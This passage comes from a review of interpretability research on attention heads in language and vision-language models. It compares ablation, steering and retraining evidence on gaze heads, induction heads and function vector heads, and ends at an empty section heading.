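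| Generated tokens, position | 0.017, 0.038 | 0.226, 0.268 | 0.033, 0.073 | −0.079, 0.025 |
| Generated tokens, object | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.247, 0.181 | 0.078, 0.102 | 0.173, 0.084 |

Some classes clearly differ from random heads in the necessity test. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched sets of random heads for each of the two classes based on question tokens and objects. Both classes had larger effects than every random set, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations. Each p-value is 1/251, the lowest that 250 draws allow, or 0.048 after the Holm correction. The other ten classes had only 20 random sets each in this test, too few for any of them to pass the correction, however large its effect.

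General damage from masking heads does not explain the result. Masking 400 random heads gave a necessity score of only 0.025, and masking the 100 heads that attend most to images gave −0.002. Those 100 include 38 to 48 heads from each class based on question tokens, so heavy attention to the image poorly predicts which heads are necessary.

Classes based on generated tokens did much better in the grid than in the test with one photograph. This may be partly a ceiling effect. The intact model gave the right answer a probability of 0.995 on single photographs, so losing useful heads might barely change the result.

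With steering, by contrast, no class did significantly better than its layer-matched random sets, with p-values between 0.14 and 1. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, even though all the sets for a given class had the same number of heads in each layer. How much the random heads normally attended to images did not predict their scores either.

The strength of the intervention probably matters. Kadir and Sonntag followed Gandikota and Bau in adding 10,000 to the attention scores, which forces a head to attend almost only to the chosen region. Even heads that normally ignore the image then have to read from it. In a small pilot, they added only 3. The two classes based on question tokens and objects then scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The pilot suggests that weaker steering is more specific, but it cannot establish this because, with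 five random sets per class, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6.

### Shared and setting-specific heads

Because many of the twelve classes overlap, Kadir and Sonntag could test shared and exclusive members separately. For pairs of classes, they masked either the shared heads or the heads exclusive to one class, and compared each group with 20 random layer-matched sets of the same size. The table shows the necessity scores, minus the average for the random sets, for pairs that involve question tokens.

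| Pair | Shared heads | Exclusive heads per class | Score of shared heads | Scores of exclusive heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics and photographs | 91 | 9 | 0.036 | −0.001, 0.001 |
| Position and object | 79 | 21 | 0.033 | 0.010, 0.005 |
| Question tokens and generated tokens | 71 | 29 | 0.029 | 0.011, −0.004 |

The shared heads had a significant effect in all three pairs, while the exclusive heads had none in any of them. In three similar pairs based on the last token, neither group had an effect. Kadir and Sonntag conclude that the shared heads are responsible for the effect.

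The null result for the exclusive heads is weak evidence because those groups are small. Kadir and Sonntag drew ten random subsets of the shared heads to match the size of each exclusive group. These subsets of 9 to 29 heads had no detectable effect either (averages between −0.004 and 0.000), so the test cannot distinguish heads that matter from heads that don't at this size.

Das had a similar problem with steering. Of the 100 heads that track speakers in an audio model, 66 to 74 were also in the top 100 in a related text-only model, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Steering only the shared heads worked almost as well as steering all 100, but so did steering the same number chosen at random from the 100. The result therefore does not show that the shared heads matter more than the rest of the 100.

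The scores of whole classes give a further reason not to dismiss the exclusive heads. In the second pair, the object-based class scored 0.114 above its random sets. Its 79 shared heads scored 0.033 alone and its 21 exclusive heads scored 0.005, which leaves an interaction of about 0.076. Masking the exclusive heads thus seems to do almost nothing while the shared heads are intact, but adds about 0.08 once the shared heads are masked. The two parts of the position-based class scored 0.033 and 0.010, which add up to nearly the 0.047 scored by the whole class.

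The interaction could mean that the exclusive heads back up the shared ones, or it could come from the ceiling on this task. Repeating the test with log-probabilities, or with the logit margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Consequences for the two claims

Kadir and Sonntag weaken but do not refute the claim that steering is specific to gaze heads. They used grids of photographs, so they have not shown that random heads could reach 83.1% on comic strips. Gandikota and Bau also tried sets of 5 to 200 heads, and their control stayed below 16% at every size. A single unusual draw could not explain this if they drew new heads for each size.

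Their control has other weaknesses. Its score rose to 38.6% when they drew the random heads from those with below-median scores instead of from layers 20 to 35. Incoherent answers counted as misses, so a low score may mean that steering random heads broke the model. In Qwen2-VL the control scored 0.0% for this reason. Kadir and Sonntag describe the scoring differently, writing that the judge in the released code must always pick a panel.

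Evidence from audio models is mixed. Heads that Das selected with the gaze score steered Qwen2-Audio to the right speaker in 64.7% of trials, against 6.0% for a random set. In another model, Ultravox, heads selected the same way succeeded in only 1.7% of trials. Dividing each head's score by its total attention to the audio gave an almost entirely different set of heads in Ultravox, which succeeded in 99.0% of trials.

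Neither group appears to have replied to Kadir and Sonntag, but *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a later paper by the gaze heads team (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), meets part of the criticism. The team used 200 pairs of prompts to find heads, 100 to choose the size of the set and 500 to test it. They patched in the heads' queries from a run with a question about another panel, which is a much more natural change than forcing attention onto a region. This moved the answer to the intended panel in 74.0% of cases for 32 newly selected heads and 64.2% for the 100 original gaze heads, compared with about 2% at most for random heads from the same layers. Of the 32 new heads, 23 are among the original 100, so the original score found many of the right heads along with others that are unnecessary for this task.

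The same paper suggests why classes based on the last token fail the necessity test. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 32 heads from attending to the image, 88.2% of answers survived, because earlier prompt tokens also carried the information. Blocking both routes left 2.6%. Gaze heads can therefore control an answer that the model could produce without them. This fits Kadir and Sonntag's finding that masking the class based on question tokens and objects had its full effect at the tokens of the question and answer options, and none at the last token.

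The evidence for visual retrieval heads is stronger, partly because masking random heads has small and consistent effects. Park and colleagues masked heads in four models on seven question-answering benchmarks. Masking visual retrieval heads lowered the score by 9 to 41 points in all 28 cases, while masking random heads changed it by less than 5 points in either direction. In the original task, the masked model still produced well-formed boxes but put them in the wrong place, which is also evidence against general damage.

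Park and colleagues found that scoring heads by attention from generated tokens identified the most important ones, while Kadir and Sonntag got larger effects with question tokens. The difference in tasks may explain this. A model that draws a box has to attend to the image while it writes the coordinates, whereas a model that answers with a single letter can extract the image information it needs while it processes the question.

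## Induction heads and function vector heads in few-shot learning

The evidence that induction heads are the source of in-context learning comes mainly from two papers. Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference and ablated heads only in small models. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy and ablated heads in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Neither paper separated induction heads from function vector (FV) heads. Yin and Steinhardt later did, and attributed most of the few-shot effect to FV heads.

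### Evidence from training and from small models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads. An induction head depends on an earlier layer to record, at each token, which token came before it, so a one-layer model normally cannot form one.

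To test whether the link was causal, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. The modified heads mixed each token's key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, with the key of the token before it:

new key(j) = w × key(j) + (1 − w) × key(j − 1)

where each head learns its own weight w between 0 and 1. One-layer models then made the same jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before. This suggests that being able to form induction heads is enough to produce the jump. It does not show that large models still depend on those heads at the end of training, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge.

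Ablations in models of up to six layers gave stronger evidence. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, and ablating most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from the context or by other means, so when an ablation damages the other means, the context improves predictions more. A class of heads can therefore be important for prediction and still look irrelevant, or even harmful, on this measure.

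For their larger models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they rated its strength as medium. They also raised the possible confound that other heads that combine information across layers might form in the same period, and that in large models those heads might matter more.

One of their examples suggests the same head could belong to both classes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an induction head processed lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue lizard: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines. This is a few-shot task, so such a head might also have a high FV score.

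The results also show that the token-loss difference is a poor guide to few-shot ability. It was about 0.4 nats in both two-layer models and the largest model, even though few-shot ability generally improves with size.

### Ablations in two larger models

Crosbie and Shutova used a similar induction score, computed on random sequences repeated four times. They then mean-ablated the top 1% and 3% of heads in Llama 3 8B (about 10 and 31 of 1,024) and InternLM2 20B (about 23 and 69 of 2,304). Their random controls had the same number of heads in each layer.

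In one task, the prompt contained ten short letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters (such as XHXH) and "Bar" if they did not, and the model had to label a new one. In another, the labels depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Examples in the two-label version never shared a word with the query, so the model could not answer by finding the same word and copying its label. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples in the prompt for two labels and twenty for four.

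| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
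| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In Llama 3, ablating ten induction heads removed most of the model's advantage over guessing on the letter task, while ablating ten random heads lowered performance by only 5.4 points. The effects in InternLM2 were mostly smaller, but ablating induction heads lowered performance more than ablating random heads in every comparison.

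Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much accuracy rose when they added ten examples to a prompt with none. In Llama 3, ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores removed 63.8% of this gain when the task was to judge whether a sentence was subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the same ablation removed 113% of the gain, so the ablated model did worse with examples than without them. On hate speech detection, there was no clear difference between ablating these heads and ablating random ones.

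To test whether the heads work by induction, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads in Llama 3 lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, almost as low as full ablation did. However, a colon comes before every label in these prompts, so the block stopped the final colon from attending to the examples' labels. A head that uses the labels to build a description of the task would also lose its input. The experiment therefore shows that attention to these positions matters, but it cannot distinguish induction heads from FV heads.

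Crosbie and Shutova claimed only that induction heads are important for few-shot learning. They noted that ablating one class of heads cannot show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

### Overlap in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They first checked that FV heads carry information about the task. For each model, they built function vectors from the top 2% of heads by FV score and inserted them a third of the way up the network while the model read shuffled examples. In every model except Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

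Induction heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and FV heads tended to be slightly deeper. Each class consisted of the top 2% of heads on its score. In seven models, the two classes had no heads in common. In the other five, they shared 5% to 15% of their heads, which would be one to three out of twenty in a model with 1,024 heads.

Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the classes are mostly distinct. The membership counts support this, but they do not show that the classes are unrelated. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random classes of twenty heads would have no heads in common about two thirds of the time, so an overlap of zero or one is consistent with chance, while an overlap of three would be unlikely.

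The percentiles show the connection more clearly. In most models, FV heads rank on average around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads rank about as high by FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank between about 50 and 100, so the typical FV head falls outside the top twenty induction heads. Ablating the top 5% or 10% of heads by induction score, however, will probably remove several FV heads.

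### Ablation with and without exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt first ablated between 1% and 20% of heads, chosen by each score, without correcting for overlap. Ablating either class lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads lowered it more than ablating induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. As more heads were ablated, the two effects converged and the two sets shared more heads.

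In the second experiment, Yin and Steinhardt ablated one class of heads but left the top 2% of the other class intact. For example, to ablate 50 induction heads, they set aside the top 2% of heads by FV score, then ablated the 50 remaining heads with the highest induction scores. Lower-ranked heads replaced the excluded ones, so the change in results cannot come from ablating fewer heads.

With this exclusion, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, ablating either class had a similar effect, although each class contains only one head at the 2% cut-off.

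In the seven models where no head belongs to both classes at the 2% cut-off, ablating up to 2% of heads removes the same heads with or without exclusion. Any difference must come from larger ablations, which include FV heads that rank below the top 2% by induction score. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the original induction effect to heads with both properties. In these seven models, such heads are FV heads whose induction scores are fairly high but below the top 2%.

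The comparison with random heads is also weakened by Yin and Steinhardt's main control, which drew heads from the whole model, whereas Crosbie and Shutova matched their controls to the layers of the induction heads. If ablating heads in the first layers is especially harmful, Yin and Steinhardt's control may do more damage than ablating random heads from the induction heads' own layers, making induction heads look less important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt also tested random heads from one target layer at a time. This shows whether the layer matters, but it does not reproduce the spread of a class over several layers.

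### The reversal on token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference under exclusion on 10,000 texts. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads had a larger effect than FV heads, the opposite of the few-shot result. The gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither class had a significantly larger effect than random heads.

This reversal explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who never claimed to measure few-shot accuracy. It also shows that FV heads are not simply the heads whose removal does the most damage to everything. But the support for induction heads is weakest in the largest models, where Olsson and colleagues most needed it.

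The token-loss difference may also miss ways that FV heads help the model throughout a text. An ablation that raises the loss by 0.2 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves the difference unchanged, and one that raises the loss more at the 50th token increases the difference. Reporting the two losses separately would show whether ablating FV heads raises both.

The result for the smallest models seems to conflict with the ablations by Olsson and colleagues, whose models had no more layers than Pythia 70M. However, Olsson and colleagues ablated heads one at a time and found the clearest effects in models without MLPs. Yin and Steinhardt ablated groups of heads, left the top FV heads intact and compared the results with those of ablating random groups.

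### Heads that change roles during training

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads in eight checkpoints saved during the training of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and continued to improve throughout training.

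Many of the heads that ended up with high FV scores had high induction scores earlier. For example, the induction score of head 17 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B rose early and then fell as its FV score increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

The absence of the opposite change, from FV head to induction head, is less informative than it appears. FV scores rise much later than induction scores, so a head has little opportunity to make that change. Heads are also classified by their scores at the end of training, so an induction head that lost its induction score while gaining a high FV score would count as an FV head. The final class of induction heads therefore contains only those that kept their induction scores.

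The first of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A model would learn the simpler mechanism first, and some heads would then replace it with a more effective one. In a summary for general readers on the paper's conference page, they call induction heads a possible "stepping stone". The conjecture fits the order in which the scores rise, but it does not explain why some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training. It also implies that preventing induction heads from forming would impede the development of FV heads. Testing this requires retraining a model.

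The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention becomes more varied, even though they can still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because ablating FV heads that lack significant induction scores still harms few-shot accuracy. They argue that these heads should matter less if induction were essential to how FV heads work.

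The exclusion experiment does not fully support that argument. It spared only the top 2% of heads by induction score, and FV heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on that score, so many of the ablated FV heads probably still had relatively high induction scores. The score may also miss some forms of induction because it measures attention on random tokens. A head that matches words by meaning, like the one that processed months and fruit, could lose part of its score on random tokens while becoming more useful in real prompts.

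Few-shot accuracy began to improve well before FV scores rose, so something other than mature FV heads must have produced the early gains. Ablating each class of heads at a checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would show whether induction heads were responsible. If they were, the attribution to FV heads would hold for the finished model but not for all of training.

### An advantage in how the heads were scored

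In the published version, Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot learning "is driven primarily by FV heads, especially in larger models". The comparison behind this conclusion favours FV heads, because only the FV score depends on few-shot performance.

Using separate tasks for scoring and testing partly addresses this problem by preventing chance effects on the test tasks from placing a head in the FV class, but the tasks may still be closely related. Yin and Steinhardt randomly divided 37 existing tasks, which include translation from English into French, German and Spanish. Of the eight tasks they added for testing, four are variations on existing ones. The other four require the model to track which items belong together, which is a stricter test of whether the result extends to new tasks.

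Using separate tasks does not remove the advantage of a causal score, and excluding heads with high FV scores from the induction class can even increase it. Suppose some induction heads are essential for few-shot learning because they copy information from the examples. If their average outputs help restore the task in a shuffled prompt, they will have high FV scores, and the experiment will exclude them before testing the induction class. The remaining induction heads would look unimportant even though induction contributed much of the few-shot performance.

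A fairer comparison would choose both classes by causal effects. For induction heads, a researcher could measure how much worse a model predicts the second copy of a random sequence when each head is ablated. A researcher could also compare heads with similar FV scores but different induction scores. If ablating the heads with higher induction scores hurts few-shot performance more, induction contributes something that the FV score does not capture. If the effect is the same, the case for FV heads becomes stronger.

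### The missing joint ablation

Yin and Steinhardt left the top FV heads intact when they ablated induction heads, so the small drop in performance could mean either that induction heads don't contribute to few-shot tasks or that FV heads can replace them.

The claim that FV heads matter is more secure than the claim that induction heads do not. Ablating FV heads caused a large loss even though the top induction heads were intact, so those induction heads could not fully replace them. If they compensated in part, the loss understates the contribution of FV heads.

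The results also suggest that FV heads in the larger models don't rely on the output of the exclusive induction heads, although induction heads tend to come slightly earlier in the network. If FV heads did rely on them, ablating the exclusive induction heads should have reduced few-shot accuracy even with every top FV head intact, but it did no more damage than ablating random heads. FV heads could still rely on induction heads that belong to both classes, since the experiment didn't ablate those.

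In the three-region design, a would stand for the exclusive induction heads, b for the exclusive FV heads and s for the shared heads. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments correspond roughly to five of the eight combinations of ablated regions: none (the intact model), a, b, a with s, and b with s. The match is approximate because they replaced excluded heads with lower-ranked ones. They did not ablate s alone, a with b, or all three, and their released scripts run one ranking at a time.

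An invented example shows why the joint runs matter. Suppose ablating the exclusive induction heads lowers accuracy by 3 points, the same as ablating random heads, and ablating the exclusive FV heads lowers it by 20. If ablating both lowers it by 23 points, induction heads contribute little whether or not the FV heads are intact. If the drop is 35 points, induction heads account for an additional 15 and can support much of the task when FV heads are missing. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments would give the same results in both cases.

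A joint experiment would need its own control, since ablating random heads might also hurt performance more once the FV heads are gone. It would also need to avoid a floor effect in accuracy, by ablating fewer FV heads or by measuring the log-probability of the right answer.

### The 2% cut-off

Yin and Steinhardt varied the share of heads they ablated from 1% to 20% but kept the cut-off for exclusion at 2%. The fixed cut-off probably does not undermine the result for induction heads. It leaves heads just below the top 2% by FV score in the induction set, which should make induction heads look more important. Even so, ablating induction heads did no more damage than ablating random heads in the larger models.

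The cut-off is a more serious problem for FV heads, because many of the ablated heads have induction scores only somewhat below those of the spared ones. Their induction behaviour could in principle account for some of the damage. However, ablating the heads with the highest induction scores did little damage when researchers spared the top FV heads, so a moderately high induction score is unlikely to explain the effect by itself. It could still matter in combination with whatever else FV heads do, as in the second conjecture. A stricter experiment would spare the top 10% or 20% of heads by induction score, but this might leave few strong FV heads to ablate.

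The largest ablations are weak evidence about induction heads. In Llama 3 8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads gave at least 0.3 of their attention to the induction positions. If other models are similar, a set containing 20% of the heads consists mostly of heads with weak induction behaviour. The results for the first few per cent are therefore the most relevant to induction heads, although exclusion also changes them least.

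Other checks in the paper support the ranking of the two classes, which did not depend on using mean ablation and was consistent across the models, apart from the near tie in Pythia 70M. FV scores showed no clear trend with model size and were very low in Llama 2 7B, so the growing importance of FV heads in larger models does not simply reflect higher FV scores. Its cause remains unexplained.

### The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova

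Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads with few-shot learning: it used the token-loss difference, ignored the correlation between induction and function vector scores, and often studied small models. Only the correlation can explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they measured few-shot accuracy in models at least as large as any that Yin and Steinhardt studied.

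The correlation may not be enough to explain the large effects Crosbie and Shutova got from the top 1% of heads, about ten in Llama 3 8B. If the overlap there resembles that in Yin and Steinhardt's models, perhaps one or two of the ten are also among the top FV heads. Those one or two would have to cause most of the fall from 91.3% to 59.7% on the letter task. This is possible, since a single head can have a large effect, but neither paper tested it.

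Differences between the tasks offer another explanation. Crosbie and Shutova used arbitrary labels that appear repeatedly in the prompt, so a model can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming a country's capital, require an answer that no example contains. The model has to recognise the task and use what it learned in training, which favours FV heads. Each attribution could therefore be right for the tasks it was based on.

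A small experiment could distinguish these explanations. A researcher could calculate FV scores for the ten heads in Llama 3, set aside any that rank high, and repeat the letter task. If accuracy still fell close to 60%, overlap could not explain the original result, and the importance of induction heads would depend on the kind of task.

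## Retraining and finer head classes as tests of the in-context learning result

Apart from Olsson and colleagues' change to the architecture, the evidence on induction heads and FV heads comes from ablating parts of finished models. A finished model was trained with all its heads present, so ablating a head can do damage unrelated to the information that head carries. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the training instead. If they weaken a class of heads from the start, the rest of the model develops around the weaker class, and they don't have to insert zeros or averages afterwards.

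Ablation shows what a finished model depends on, while retraining shows whether a model can acquire an ability without the class. Suppose a model normally solves a task with induction heads but learns another method if those heads are weak. Ablation would show a large drop in performance and retraining would show none, and both results would be correct. A model can also compensate more easily during retraining, because it has all of training to learn a substitute.

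### Training without credit for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. One was an ordinary model. For the other they used a rule called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The rule leaves a token out of the training loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the context:

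leave out x(j) if, for some earlier i, x(i−1) = x(j−1) and x(i) = x(j)

If a text mentions "Harry Potter" twice and each name is one token, the rule omits the second "Potter" but keeps the second "Harry". The model still reads the omitted tokens, but its predictions of them do not count. The rule omitted 31.7% of all tokens.

To measure copying, Şahin and colleagues showed each model 25 random tokens and then the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's. The HAPAX model also did worse on most tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. When the task was to pick the first of three words, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

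The more important test used 34 tasks that normally require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% on them and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the examples did not contain the right answer, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

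| Tasks (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
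| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model's lead in the last two columns is less impressive than it looks, because the rule penalizes copying as well as no longer rewarding it. At every position that still counts in training, the token that an induction head would copy is wrong, because the rule leaves out the positions where it is right. The model therefore learns to avoid repeating pairs of tokens. In a few-shot prompt, the same punctuation usually comes before every answer, so repeating an answer also repeats a pair. A HAPAX model should tend to avoid answers it has already seen, which helps when the examples exclude the right answer and hurts when they include it.

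The sentiment task fits this explanation. Excluding the right answer from the examples lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% but raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", all five examples then carry the wrong label, and a model is correct only when it gives the label it has not seen in them.

The tasks on translation and on word forms and meanings give better evidence, because their averages hardly change when the examples are allowed to contain the answer. The HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on both groups, so learning such tasks does not seem to require strong token copying. Accuracy on translation was very low in both models, but HAPAX also did better in a second pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, scoring 13.3% against the ordinary model's 9.6%.

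### The induction heads that remained

HAPAX weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 during training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Two further pairs of training runs gave 8 and 9 such heads in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. Many of the HAPAX model's high-scoring heads no longer copied. Six of its top ten lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the ordinary model's top ten.

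The HAPAX model also developed FV heads, and ablating them harmed performance on non-copying tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest induction scores did. This result counts against one of Yin and Steinhardt's conjectures, that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. If FV heads had to begin as strong induction heads, a model with almost no strong induction heads should have had difficulty forming them. A weaker form of the conjecture is still possible, in which weak induction behaviour could be enough for an FV head to develop. Tracing the induction scores of the HAPAX model's FV heads back through training would test this weaker form.

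The first version of the study, posted in November 2025, stated that copying of this kind "is not essential" for learning non-copying tasks in context. The revised version, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), concludes only that the two are less closely linked during training than researchers had supposed. This more cautious conclusion is better supported, since about a third of the copying accuracy remained.

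Neither version shows that ordinary models do not rely on induction. Ablating just two previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with information, brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. The HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually as more of these heads were removed. The two models therefore seem to solve the tasks differently, and an ordinary model may depend on heads that a HAPAX model does not need. But previous-token heads have other uses, so this result alone does not show that induction plays a role.

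Retraining also clarifies what the token-loss difference measures. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads on this measure. In the two additional runs, it settled at about 0.42 nats in the ordinary models and fell below zero in the HAPAX models. But when Sahin and colleagues used only tokens that induction could not predict, the two kinds of model did not differ significantly. The usual measure thus mostly reflects copying, and a class of heads can matter greatly for it without mattering for tasks such as naming capitals.

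Before they settled on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. In one attempt, they penalised the attention pattern that defines these heads. Induction scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads learned to collect the information from a neighbouring token. In another attempt, they reset any head whose induction score rose above 0.3, and the 160-million-parameter model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. A low induction score is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to copy, at least when training has discouraged the attention pattern.

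### Training with extra copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, changed training in the opposite direction. They inserted passages of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse order or in a mixture of both. At first a passage preceded half of the natural texts, and the proportion fell steadily to zero by the end of training. The models ranged from 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, and all models of a given size received the same number of training steps.

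The extra copying made induction heads appear in earlier layers at the two smaller model sizes, but few-shot accuracy did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on 19 short tasks, many of them from Todd and colleagues' collection. It also had stronger early induction heads than any model trained with extra copying, so the intervention did not strengthen the heads it targeted at this size. Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the inserted passages displaced natural text.

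Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks, first for induction heads and then for random heads.

| Training | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6, +17.0 | −14.6, −4.2 | −19.5, −4.0 |
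| Same-order copies | −4.9, +7.3 | −10.3, +3.8 | −14.5, −2.6 |
| Reversed copies | −5.3, +5.3 | −8.3, −1.2 | −12.9, +0.7 |
| Mixture | −19.2, 0.0 | −12.5, 0.0 | −8.7, −4.0 |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on natural text rely most on their induction heads, while extra copying produces more redundant ones. The first number in each cell supports this at every size, but the controls that ablate random heads weaken it. At 0.5 billion parameters, ablating induction heads in the model trained on same-order copies did 14.1 points more damage than ablating random heads. The margin was only 10.4 points in the model trained on natural text. At 1 billion, the margin was 15.5 points for natural text, close to the 13.6 points for reversed copies.

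The ablated sets also contained many heads that do not perform induction. Each layer had at most 24 heads, so the researchers ablated the top 2% by taking one head per layer, or 30 heads in the largest models. Only 12 of these 30 heads had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, and only six did in the model trained on same-order copies. The smaller loss in the second model may simply mean that the ablation removed fewer induction heads.

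The study also did not separate induction heads from FV heads, so it does not show which class produced the losses. Its main contribution is to distinguish a class that shows up clearly in its scores from a class that the model needs. More training on copying did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy, which agrees with the HAPAX result that less copying does not necessarily reduce it.

### Recognising the labels and choosing among them

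Few-shot accuracy depends on at least two abilities. To classify a film review from examples, a model has to recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" (task recognition) and work out which one fits the new review (task learning). Yang and colleagues, whose scores for these abilities were described earlier as a cause of overlap, looked for separate heads responsible for each.

Let a be a head's output at the last token and u(y) the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of label y. P is the projection onto the space spanned by all the label vectors, so Pa is the part of the output that can be built from them. For a correct label y*, the scores are

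task recognition score = ‖Pa‖

task learning score = average over wrong labels y of a · (u(y*) − u(y)) / ‖Pa‖

The first score measures how much of a head's output concerns the labels, and the second measures how strongly that part favours the correct label. Because the first score uses a length, it ignores direction, so a head that lowers the logits of all the labels can score as high as one that raises them.

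Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of Llama 3 8B's heads on each score, about 30 heads, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the task recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels, whether or not they were correct, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also collapsed. Without the task learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but about 90% of answers were still valid labels. Few-shot accuracy alone would not have been enough to show that the two ablations did different kinds of harm.

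Changing the prompts gave a similar separation. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving nothing to learn about which text goes with which label, ablating the task learning heads made hardly any difference. When they kept the texts but replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", ablating the task recognition heads had a much smaller effect. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two abilities are independent. The results also suggest that the recognition heads are tied to particular kinds of label, and that other heads take over when the labels change.

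In the steering experiments, the researchers summed the outputs of each class of heads over few-shot prompts and inserted the result into prompts without examples, much as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors. On classification tasks, the outputs of task recognition heads restored accuracy to about its few-shot level, while the outputs of task learning heads had weaker effects. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers, the task learning heads produced the larger improvement, as rated by another language model.

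The attribution to FV heads is therefore ambiguous, because a class of heads that restores accuracy may have supplied the range of possible answers, the rule for choosing among them, or both. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks have open-ended answers, so recognising a small set of labels cannot explain their whole result. Applying both scores to their FV heads would show how much of the result each ability explains.

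### Strong overlap with few shared members

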